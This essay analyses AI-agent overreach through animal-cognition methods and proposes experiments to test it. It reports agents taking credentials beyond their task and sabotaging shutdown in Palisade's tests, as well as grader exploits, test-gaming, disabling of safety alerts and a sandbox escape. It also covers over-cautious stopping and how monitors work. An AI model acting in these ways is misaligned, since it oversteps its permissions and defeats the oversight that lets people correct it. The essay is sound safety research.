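Morgan's canon still significantly influences research into animal minds despite many critiques, as Fitzpatrick notes in *Against Morgan's Canon*. Morgan wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, one reading of his argument rests on evolution instead. Higher faculties evolve from lower ones and are therefore rarer, so an explanation that relies on a lower faculty is more likely at the outset.

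Language models don't share that history. They learn to continue human writing, which is full of plans and precautions, before reinforcement learning can give them any habits with tools. Morgan also came to accept richer explanations for species that had shown high intelligence in other ways, and a model that has disproved a conjecture in geometry has arguably shown such intelligence. But an agent that can look ahead may not have done so when it took a password.

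One explanation can also be simpler than another because its parts are simpler or because it has fewer of them. The agents in Jha and colleagues' error experiment might have a separate habit for each kind of error, so that a refused permission triggers one response and a missing web page another. Each habit would be simpler than a single process that works out what is in the way, but there would be more of them. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* argues that simplicity should help researchers think of rival hypotheses but should play no part in choosing between them. On that view, people who favour the precaution account should describe the crudest habit that could have produced the behaviour in a log, then find a case where a precautionary agent would behave differently from one with that habit.

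### Nim's sentences

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. This may have been a new description, but her trainers had no estimate of how often she would produce a sensible pair of signs by chance.

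The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that apes could use language, documented every session with his chimpanzee, Nim. The recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs they expected. Terrace also wondered whether Nim had simply learned that making lots of signs for food or tickles brought them sooner. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange. An agent with a persistence habit would similarly make attempt after attempt until one worked, and somebody who saw only the successful attempt might mistake it for foresight.

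Summerfield and colleagues find the same failings in research on scheming, which they say relies on anecdotes and vague theories, lacks control conditions and uses unduly mentalistic language. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. They point out that a researcher had suggested the site and did the browsing for the model.

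The criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* applies to some of the most striking evidence for precaution, such as a single agent's estimate of its odds of spoiling its submission. It applies less to the experiments that changed one condition at a time, most of which came after the paper.

People who attribute overreach to habit must meet the same standards, because they too are making a claim about what happens inside the agent. The philosophers Andrews and Huss, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that sceptics about animal minds must explain why their own hypothesis should be the default. Summerfield and colleagues also accept that agents set intermediate goals without instruction, such as downloading a useful software library. Taking a password in case the job needs it is much the same kind of step. Their argument therefore casts more doubt on how often agents take access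 as a precaution than on whether they could.

### Acting sensibly without thinking first

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued against the assumption that people act intelligently only if they first think of a reason or rule and then follow it. People can choose and apply a rule well or badly. If doing this well required thinking of a second rule, they would need a third rule to apply the second, and so on, so nobody could ever begin. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the same point about written instructions. Instructions that call for a screwdriver are no use to someone who doesn't know how to use one.

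Ryle imagines a good chess player who teaches a poor one every tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player can recite them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position.

On Ryle's view, prudent behaviour is not evidence of a prudent thought beforehand, which helps critics of the precaution account in one way. An experienced electrician may ask for the key to the meter cupboard while thinking about lunch. But she is still taking a precaution, since she wouldn't have asked if the caretaker had been staying all day. Ryle would judge her good sense by what she does across such cases, and the precaution account can judge an agent's the same way.

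A model that reasons in writing before it acts seems to match the picture Ryle rejected. But if an agent would write "This credential may be useful later" about any credential, writing it doesn't make the login prudent, just as reciting a maxim doesn't make a chess move good. The model also produces each word of its reasoning without first writing out a reason for choosing it, so any skill it has in reasoning can't all be in the text.

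Some philosophers reply that skilled people know the rules implicitly, without formulating them. Ryle called this a "shuffle", because someone could have all this implicit knowledge and still not know how to use it. Researchers can at least look for such knowledge in a language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes, simple tools meant to read one kind of information from a model's activations, to search for information about an agent's goal before and after it reasons. Finding that information would show that the agent had it, but not that the agent used it, which is close to Ryle's complaint.

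### Attributions that make predictions

Daniel Dennett, who had been Ryle's student, proposed a test for when we can justifiably say that something has beliefs and aims. We treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should do given the beliefs and aims we attribute to it, and predict that it will do that. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He thought that if these predictions reliably succeed where simpler descriptions fail, the thing does have those beliefs and aims, whatever it is made of.

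Summerfield and colleagues use the same term for a human weakness, the tendency to see beliefs and desires in anything that behaves a little like a person. This tendency is strong enough that when the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people a film of moving shapes in 1944, almost all of them described it in human terms, such as fighting or chasing. But an attribution meets Dennett's stricter standard only if it correctly predicts cases that nobody has looked at yet.

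We can predict very little from the claim that the agent wanted the password. If it took the password in case the repair needed administrator rights, we can predict that it would have left the password alone had it known the fault was in the test file, and that a second administrator account would have served it just as well.

Someone who favours the habit explanation can explain each of these results after the fact by adding another habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same kind of dispute about chimpanzees, in which the primatologists Tomasello and Call object that explaining the animals' social behaviour by learned rules requires a new rule for every experiment.

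This objection is good only if the precaution account correctly predicts new cases, and its record so far is mixed. It correctly predicts that vaguer requests lead agents to use more tools than they need. It also predicts that an unsure agent will check before acting, but many agents chose between two scripts without opening either.

### Worthless food

The prediction about uselessness matters most because psychologists use it to distinguish two kinds of action. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, explain that an animal performs a goal-directed action for the outcome it expects, while a cue triggers a habitual action regardless of what the outcome is now worth. Psychologists tell the two apart through outcome devaluation, which means making the outcome worthless after training.

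In classic experiments in the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. They then made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness, and gave the rats the lever again without any food. Rats that had been pressing to get the food should now have pressed less. Adams found that moderately trained rats did, but heavily trained rats kept pressing, as *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* recounts.

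In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained such results by two ways of valuing an action. A model-free system stores a value Q for the action and adjusts it after each result:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that the action has just earned, and α sets how quickly the value changes. A model-based system remembers what each action leads to and calculates the value when it needs it:

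V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and U(o) is what that outcome is worth now.

Suppose α is 0.1 and a rat has pressed the lever fifty times for food worth 1, so Q, the model-free value of pressing, has risen from 0 to 0.99. The rat then eats the food away from the lever and it makes the rat ill, so the food is now worth −1. The model-based value of pressing drops to −1 immediately, but Q stays at 0.99 because the rat hasn't pressed since. If the rat pressed again and got the same food, Q would take seven presses to fall below zero. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain relies on whichever system's estimate is more certain, which tends to be the model-based one early in training and the model-free one after long practice.

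The seven presses show why the test has to be run without the food, since a rat acting from habit will also stop if pressing keeps bringing something nasty. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, one group of rats ignored the devaluation at first, but pressed less once the lever delivered the food again. Similarly, an agent that tries a dead login, gets an error and gives up has shown only that it can learn from failure.

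Long training made Adams's rats act on habit, but it doesn't always have this effect, so an agent trained on an enormous number of attempts doesn't necessarily run on habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, even after at least 100 training sessions, rats pressed less for alcohol when they had just had some. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found rats sensitive to devaluation after 8 days of training but not after 2 or 16, so an animal can also fail the test because it has had too little training. Schulz and Scheuber report that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining them, and failed each time.

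Habit and purpose can also operate together. The rats in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* that kept pressing regardless of the food's value did so out of habit, but they went to the food tray less often. An agent might collect credentials out of habit but choose sensibly what to do with them.

### Telling an agent that its access is worthless

An experimenter could restart the library agent many times from just before it reaches the administrator's login, as in the resampling test. She would tell some copies that the login no longer gives access to anything. She would tell others that scoring has ended but the library still needs its notices sent. A control group would get an irrelevant message.

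| Result | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves a worthless login alone | Its choice depends on what the login can do | Whether it wants access for the job or for a pass, and whether it cares about permission |
| It takes a worthless login | Usefulness didn't determine its choice | Whether it acted from habit, disbelieved the message or misunderstood it |
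| It stops taking a working login once scoring has ended | It probably wanted the login for a pass | Whether it thought the whole job was over |
| It still takes a working login after scoring has ended | A pass wasn't its only reason | Whether it acted from precaution, from habit or because it thought it had permission |

Misunderstanding is a real possibility, as a study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder shows. According to Schulz and Scheuber, Gillan and colleagues found that patients more often kept responding for outcomes they had been told were worthless. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome, so their persistence may not have been excessive habit. The experimenter should therefore ask the agent after the test what it thinks the login opens. The rats' fewer visits to the food tray provided the same kind of check by confirming that the food had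 lost its value.

Agents may also disbelieve what they are told. The agents in the Hugging Face attack worried about a check that OpenAI had never set up, and an agent that reads "scoring has ended" may suspect that the announcement is part of the test. A list of active accounts that omits the administrator's would probably be more convincing than a message about the login. An agent might also not use the login only because it was trained to ignore anything described as cancelled. To rule this out, the experimenter could make the login useless in an unfamiliar way, for example by moving the locked records to a paper file.

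The results will probably be mixed. If the agent took a working login in 60% of runs and a worthless one in 20%, the working login's usefulness would account for the difference of 40 percentage points, and habit or misunderstanding would account for the remaining 20.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for trained agents but have not run it. They warn that behaviour alone would be weak evidence, because an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways. They would therefore also switch off the pathway inside the agent that links a cue directly to a response. If excessive habit was the problem, the agent should then become sensitive to the outcome again. This test works only if researchers can tell the agent's habitual parts from its goal-directed parts.

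The idea comes from research on learned helplessness. Animals given inescapable shocks later fail to escape shocks even when they can. For decades psychologists thought the animals had learned that nothing they did mattered. On a rival account, passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and animals that can end the shocks learn to suppress that response. Both accounts predicted the same behaviour until Amat and colleagues silenced one brain region in rats while the rats were ending shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but in a new escape task a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the rival account had predicted.

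### Both trained and deliberate

If an agent passed every test for precaution, the fact that training rewarded its behavior would not show that the precaution wasn't deliberate. Research on western scrub jays shows why. The birds hide food for later, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they avoid searching for a worm once it would have spoiled. Natural selection presumably explains why jays can do this, since storing food helps a bird survive when supplies vary. That explanation is compatible with the claim that a jay remembers what it hid and when.

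Reinforcement learning could explain an agent's precautions in the same way. It strengthens whatever led to the reward, as Turner argued, and on long tasks this could include thinking about what the task may yet require. The agent's precautions would then be both trained and deliberate. The training update is model-free in Daw and colleagues' sense, because it makes steps that preceded a reward more likely without calculating where they lead, but it can strengthen a procedure that does calculate this. Language models could do some of this calculation even before companies trained them as agents. Schulz and Scheuber cite a text-based choice task in which GPT-3 showed signs of planning from a record of which actions led to which outcomes.

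Training can still affect how good an agent's judgements are. Suppose 30% of the jobs an agent was trained on needed administrator access, but only 1% do in the office where it now works. In the database example, taking the access early made sense when the chance of needing it was above 15%. If the agent still assumes 30%, it will take access for nearly every job and almost never use it. This would look like a habit, but the agent would leave the login alone as soon as it learned that it was useless. More accurate information about the office's jobs should also correct its behaviour, but wouldn't help if the cause were a habit.

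### Fixed ends and flexible means

Calling the behavior "reflex" or "instinct" understates how much thought agents put into it. As Cotra argued about the attack on Hugging Face, tics may explain parts of the agents' plan but not all of it.

People also tend to demand more of other minds than of their own. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as judging animals by an inflated idea of human intelligence. Many people take an umbrella to work without comparing the trouble of carrying it with the chance of rain, and they leave it at home in a dry week. If that counts as precaution, an agent can also take precautions without weighing every downside.

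On an intermediate view, agents have a fixed goal but flexible means. Such an agent can find many routes to finishing its task, abandon the ones that fail and secure access it may need later. It doesn't consider whether the task is still worth finishing. It would pass a devaluation test of its means by leaving a worthless login alone, but it would fail a devaluation test of its goal, because it would keep looking for a working login even if the librarian told it that the notices no longer mattered.

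Existing tests of goal-directedness mostly examine how an agent pursues its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* changes the layout of a grid that an agent must cross, without changing its difficulty, to see whether the agent's behaviour stays directed at its goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), an agent builds a tower of blocks that collapses partway through. The paper treats trying again as a natural sign of goal-directedness, but an agent that couldn't stop would also try again. To tell the difference, a test would have to tell the agent that nobody needs the tower any more. The paper also counts how many measurements an agent takes before it settles on an estimate, but acknowledges that this count doesn't distinguish "between habitual and deliberate behavior", because language models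 can get stuck repeating the same output.

The fixed-end position fits the Hugging Face agents quite well, since they spent days looking for ways past the scorer. It fits GPT-5's behaviour in *ImpossibleBench* less well, because the model usually stopped trying to pass once it could ask for human help. Perhaps an agent's goal stays fixed only while it sees no acceptable way to stop.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues, as *AI 2027* did, a forecast he helped write, that training AIs to act as agents gives them goals at several levels. An AI would "want", in his quotation marks, to succeed at its current task, to perform the kinds of action that helped it succeed before, and to gain capabilities that make it more successful in general.

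These goals correspond roughly to score-directed reasoning, habit, and precaution that extends beyond a single task. Alexander's example of a previously rewarded action is the calculator bug in GPT-5.1, which he says led the model to silently add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries. Calling this a goal blurs the distinction that devaluation is meant to draw, because the model did the sum even though it never achieved anything. But Alexander's view explains how one agent could show habit, score-directed reasoning and some forethought in the same run.

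The precaution account's weakness is that its three kinds of goal can explain almost any log. Devaluation would make the account easier to test. Once the library's notices have gone out and the agent knows that scoring is over, the goal of succeeding at the task gives it no reason to take anything more. An agent repeating actions that worked before might still copy a login it knows is dead. If the agent instead ignored dead logins and looked for one that would still work next month, that would be evidence that it wanted capabilities in general.

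## Which changes to training or instructions reduce overreach?

Clearer instructions have the best-documented effect. In one experiment, telling agents which instruction took priority ended their resistance to being shut down. OpenAI reports that a model stayed within bounds for longer after the company trained it to remember its instructions. The company only recently expanded its use of rewards for stopping safely, and it hasn't published results for that change alone.

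These remedies are also rough tests of the explanations. If agents take extra access as a precaution, fuller task descriptions and an easy way to ask for access should help most. If they press on out of habit, rewards for stopping should help most, and if they mistake or forget their limits, clearer or better-remembered instructions should. But the same remedy can reduce overreach from different causes, so its success doesn't necessarily show which one was responsible.

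### Which instruction comes first

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This is overreach because the task gives the agent no authority over that mechanism.

In Palisade's experiment, an agent solves a series of maths problems and runs a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learns that its next request will shut it down. If it allows the shutdown, it can't finish the series and submit its answers. Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after a warning that it must comply.

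In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted how often the agent complied immediately.

| What the experimenters told the agent | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the notice arrived | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might come, and it must comply | 84% |
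| Complying takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after the shutdown | 100% |
| Nothing until it had submitted its answers, then to shut down | 100% |

The 7% covers only episodes in which the agent immediately asked for the next problem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted everything else as a failure, including saving its work or submitting answers early, so the other 93% did not necessarily involve sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as a failure. After the warning, though, some of the remaining failures in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test were attempts to tamper with the shutdown program.

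Many agents seem to have misread their situation. An AI judge checked whether non-compliant agents had wondered if the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. It found that they had in 33% of non-compliant episodes without a warning and 89% of those with one. With the warning, the share of all episodes in which an agent disobeyed without wondering this fell from about 62% to 2%. The share in which an agent wondered this and disobeyed fell less, from about 31% to 14%. Most of the agents that disobeyed despite the warning may have thought they were supposed to solve a puzzle.

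The clarified instructions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini across 500 episodes. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 episodes, so its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If the agents had a reflex to get past any obstacle, a sentence about priorities should not have removed it. However, the new prompt also told the agent to keep requesting problems, because some agents had thought that complying meant doing nothing. That instruction may account for some of the rise in compliance from 84% to 100%.

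Google DeepMind attributes the resistance to ambiguous instructions, but ambiguity doesn't explain why an agent chooses one interpretation over another. Whenever an agent failed to comply after the warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. Training may have inclined agents to finish tasks, and the ambiguity may have let them act on that inclination. If so, the clearer prompt worked without removing the inclination.

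Palisade accepts much of this. It says it never claimed that the models had a survival drive, and it agrees that something like a drive to complete tasks is a large part of the cause. It disagrees partly about how completely instructions solve the problem. Palisade tried clearer wording and different positions for the instruction, and some resistance remained. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own version of the test, those prompts also worked less well than the ones they had written. So an instruction that seems clear to its author can still fail, and the developer may not find out until an agent disobeys it.

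### A fix for one behaviour or for the reasoning behind it

One commenter on the Google DeepMind post thought it had missed the point. An agent may recognise that staying on helps with almost any goal and still obey an instruction to allow shutdown, because it currently gives explicit instructions more weight. The commenter argued that developers can't write an instruction for every harmful step that might help an agent. A prompt about shutdown, for instance, wouldn't stop the agent from reporting its user to the government.

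One of the investigators replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, an agent resists shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off. In the general kind, training has made the agent preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The investigator thought the narrow kind and ordinary obedience explained all the results, but didn't rule out the general kind. The agents complied fully once they had submitted their answers, which supports this view, since a strong general drive would have given them a reason to resist then too.

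The commenter answered that the narrow reasoning was already the worrying kind. An agent that thinks harder will find that the same steps help with more tasks, so it won't need a separate drive to take them more widely.

If the commenter is right, developers will have to write more instructions about particular barriers as agents find more uses for access. But a general rule about priorities might cover many cases at once if agents are mostly unsure what their users want. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving agents a rule about shutdown and then testing them on something it doesn't mention, such as copying a spare login. If the agents copied fewer logins, that would suggest they had learned something broader about their limits from the rule.

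### Remembering an instruction

OpenAI found that its long-running model, which spent an hour leaving its sandbox to publish a result, got worse at remembering instructions as its attempts grew longer. When the company trained it to remember them, it "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (attempts). This is some of the best evidence that forgetting contributes to overreach, because the training targeted forgetting.

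It is hard to know how much forgetting contributes to overreach, because OpenAI gives no rates from before and after the training. The training may also have improved more than memory. If it rewarded the model for still following an early instruction hours later, it rewarded obeying as well as remembering, and may have made the model give more weight to limits it had never forgotten. Coding agents have broken rules they had just quoted, which better recall alone would not have prevented.

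Repeating the instruction just before agents reach a barrier, without retraining them, would test whether they overreach because they forget the instruction or because they disregard it. If a reminder in the tenth hour reduced overreach as much as the training did, forgetting would be the likely cause. If agents read the reminder and overreached anyway, developers would need to change how much weight agents give the instruction.

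An agent can also remember a limit but believe that somebody has lifted it. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent planning to run unauthorised code on the company's systems wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead. This suggests that it took the message as permission, though OpenAI says it forgot its qualms. If it did take the message as permission, a reminder of the original limit might not have been enough.

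OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. It is also developing tasks where a model must keep to its original permissions after finding new tools, exposed credentials or "persuasive peers".

### Judging how the agent did the task

In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says it is also expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the spreadsheet example, giving half marks for an honest report still left the unauthorised workaround better rewarded, so a grader would also have to recognise the workaround.

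One of OpenAI's training runs shows how a grader that checks only the result can reward an agent for ignoring a limit. An agent had to recreate a software package. It found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and received a high reward. Beforehand it had written, "allowed? We just need solve. Fine." The agent was right to ask whether this was allowed, but its reward did not depend on the answer. A grader that detected the copying could have rewarded the agent for asking a person instead.

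Such graders work only if they catch most of the overreach. Suppose that in the eight spreadsheet attempts, the grader now gives full marks to an honest report and none to a workaround it detects. If it detects only one of the two workarounds, the missed one and the honest report each have an advantage of +1.73, while the detected one has −0.58. The update still makes workarounds more likely overall, and it favours the kind that the grader misses.

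OpenAI's proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, published in September 2026, try to reduce this risk. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend checking training tasks, both with AI agents and by hand, so that models earn fewer rewards for hacks. Under the guidelines, graders should penalise attempts to exploit the testing environment, but automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is because penalising that reasoning can teach models to hide their intentions, as Baker and colleagues found.

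If overreach fell after this training, that would reveal little about its original cause. An agent with a persistence habit might have learned a new response to refusals. A score-directed agent would stop because stopping is now rewarded, and a precautionary agent might ask for access instead of taking it because asking is now rewarded too. Researchers could learn more by then giving the agents broken tasks unlike those in training and convincing them that nobody would score the work. A score-directed agent might go back to its workarounds, while one that had learned a habit of stopping should still stop.

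### Results since the new training

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first major test of OpenAI's changes. In realistic tests of computer work, it was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions, taking excessive access or getting round controls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits improvements ranging from the choice of text in initial training to the grading in reinforcement learning.

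Nobody can tell from the comparison whether the new grading made Astra behave better, because OpenAI made these changes together and Astra also differs from Sol in other ways. Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised some of the tests. A few days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

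OpenAI's agents have continued to overreach. In October 2026, the company disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts meant to flag misbehaviour, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" and was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring, which would be a different problem from forgetting an instruction.

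In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, but cannot yet fully rely on its models' alignment to prevent harm. It favours training its most advanced models without live internet access, so that an agent that does persist can reach fewer systems.

### The same model in a different setting

Changing a model's software environment and instructions can greatly reduce overreach without retraining. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in ChatGPT's software with ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request.

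The model was the same in both settings, so any habit it learned in training was present in both. The result therefore counts against a habit that every obstacle triggers, but it is compatible with a habit that depends on the setting.

The other explanations can also account for the drop. ChatGPT's instructions may make the limits clearer, or its software may make it easier for the agent to stop and return to the user. A score-directed agent might also see fewer signs of a test in ChatGPT and so have less reason to worry about a scorer. Because OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, each change would need to be tested separately to show which one mattered. Removing instructions one at a time could then show which of them had an effect.

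### Telling a model in training that cheating is allowed

Developers also worry that a model that learns to cheat on one kind of task will misbehave elsewhere. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites research in which models trained to cheat on harmless tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. It also cites research on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards.

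Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on coding tasks that they can pass by altering the tests. She tells one copy that this is acceptable and says nothing about it to the other. Both copies alter the tests and earn the same rewards. If the copy that had permission then misbehaves less on other tasks, what the model learned must depend on whether its instructions allowed it to alter the tests, because training that merely strengthened those actions should have left both copies behaving much the same.

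A simple reflex can't easily explain that difference, since the obstacle, the action and the reward were the same for both copies. The difference would make more sense if the copy without permission had learned something general, such as that it ignores rules that get in its way, while the other had learned only to follow an unusual instruction. This doesn't show that either copy took precautions, since a model can respond to the meaning of an instruction without looking ahead.

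The copy with permission may still have learned to misbehave only when a prompt resembles the one from its training. *Conditional misalignment* warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers. A developer who tested the model only on ordinary prompts might think the remedy had worked, so she should also test prompts that resemble the training instruction but don't grant permission. For overreach, she could use tasks where the agent finds a login that nobody has said it may use.

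### When agents stop too soon

Remedies that make agents more cautious can make them less useful. OpenAI's first safeguards on its long-running model were deliberately conservative. They included a monitor that could pause a session and alert the user. The company has since been tuning the safeguards to cut unnecessary interruptions.

Interruptions can do more harm than they prevent. In an invented example, an agent meets a refusal in 20 of 100 office tasks, but 18 of these are temporary faults that a retry would fix. If it stops every time and each needless stop takes 10 minutes of somebody's day, the office loses 180 minutes. If it never stops, it overreaches once, and somebody spends 300 minutes repairing the damage. Stopping is better here, but if each needless stop took 20 minutes, the office would lose 360 minutes and be better off with the overreach. A rare but disastrous breach would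 make stopping the better choice again.

Caution and usefulness don't always conflict. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But refusing a request at the start is easier to undo than abandoning a job after six hours, and an agent in the middle of a job has to judge whether a barrier is a malfunction or a deliberate restriction.

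Developers could measure whether an agent knows when to stop by mixing broken tasks with tasks that a short wait would fix. An agent that stops on 90% of the broken tasks and 10% of the others has learned to tell them apart. An agent that stops on 60% of each has only learned to give up more often.
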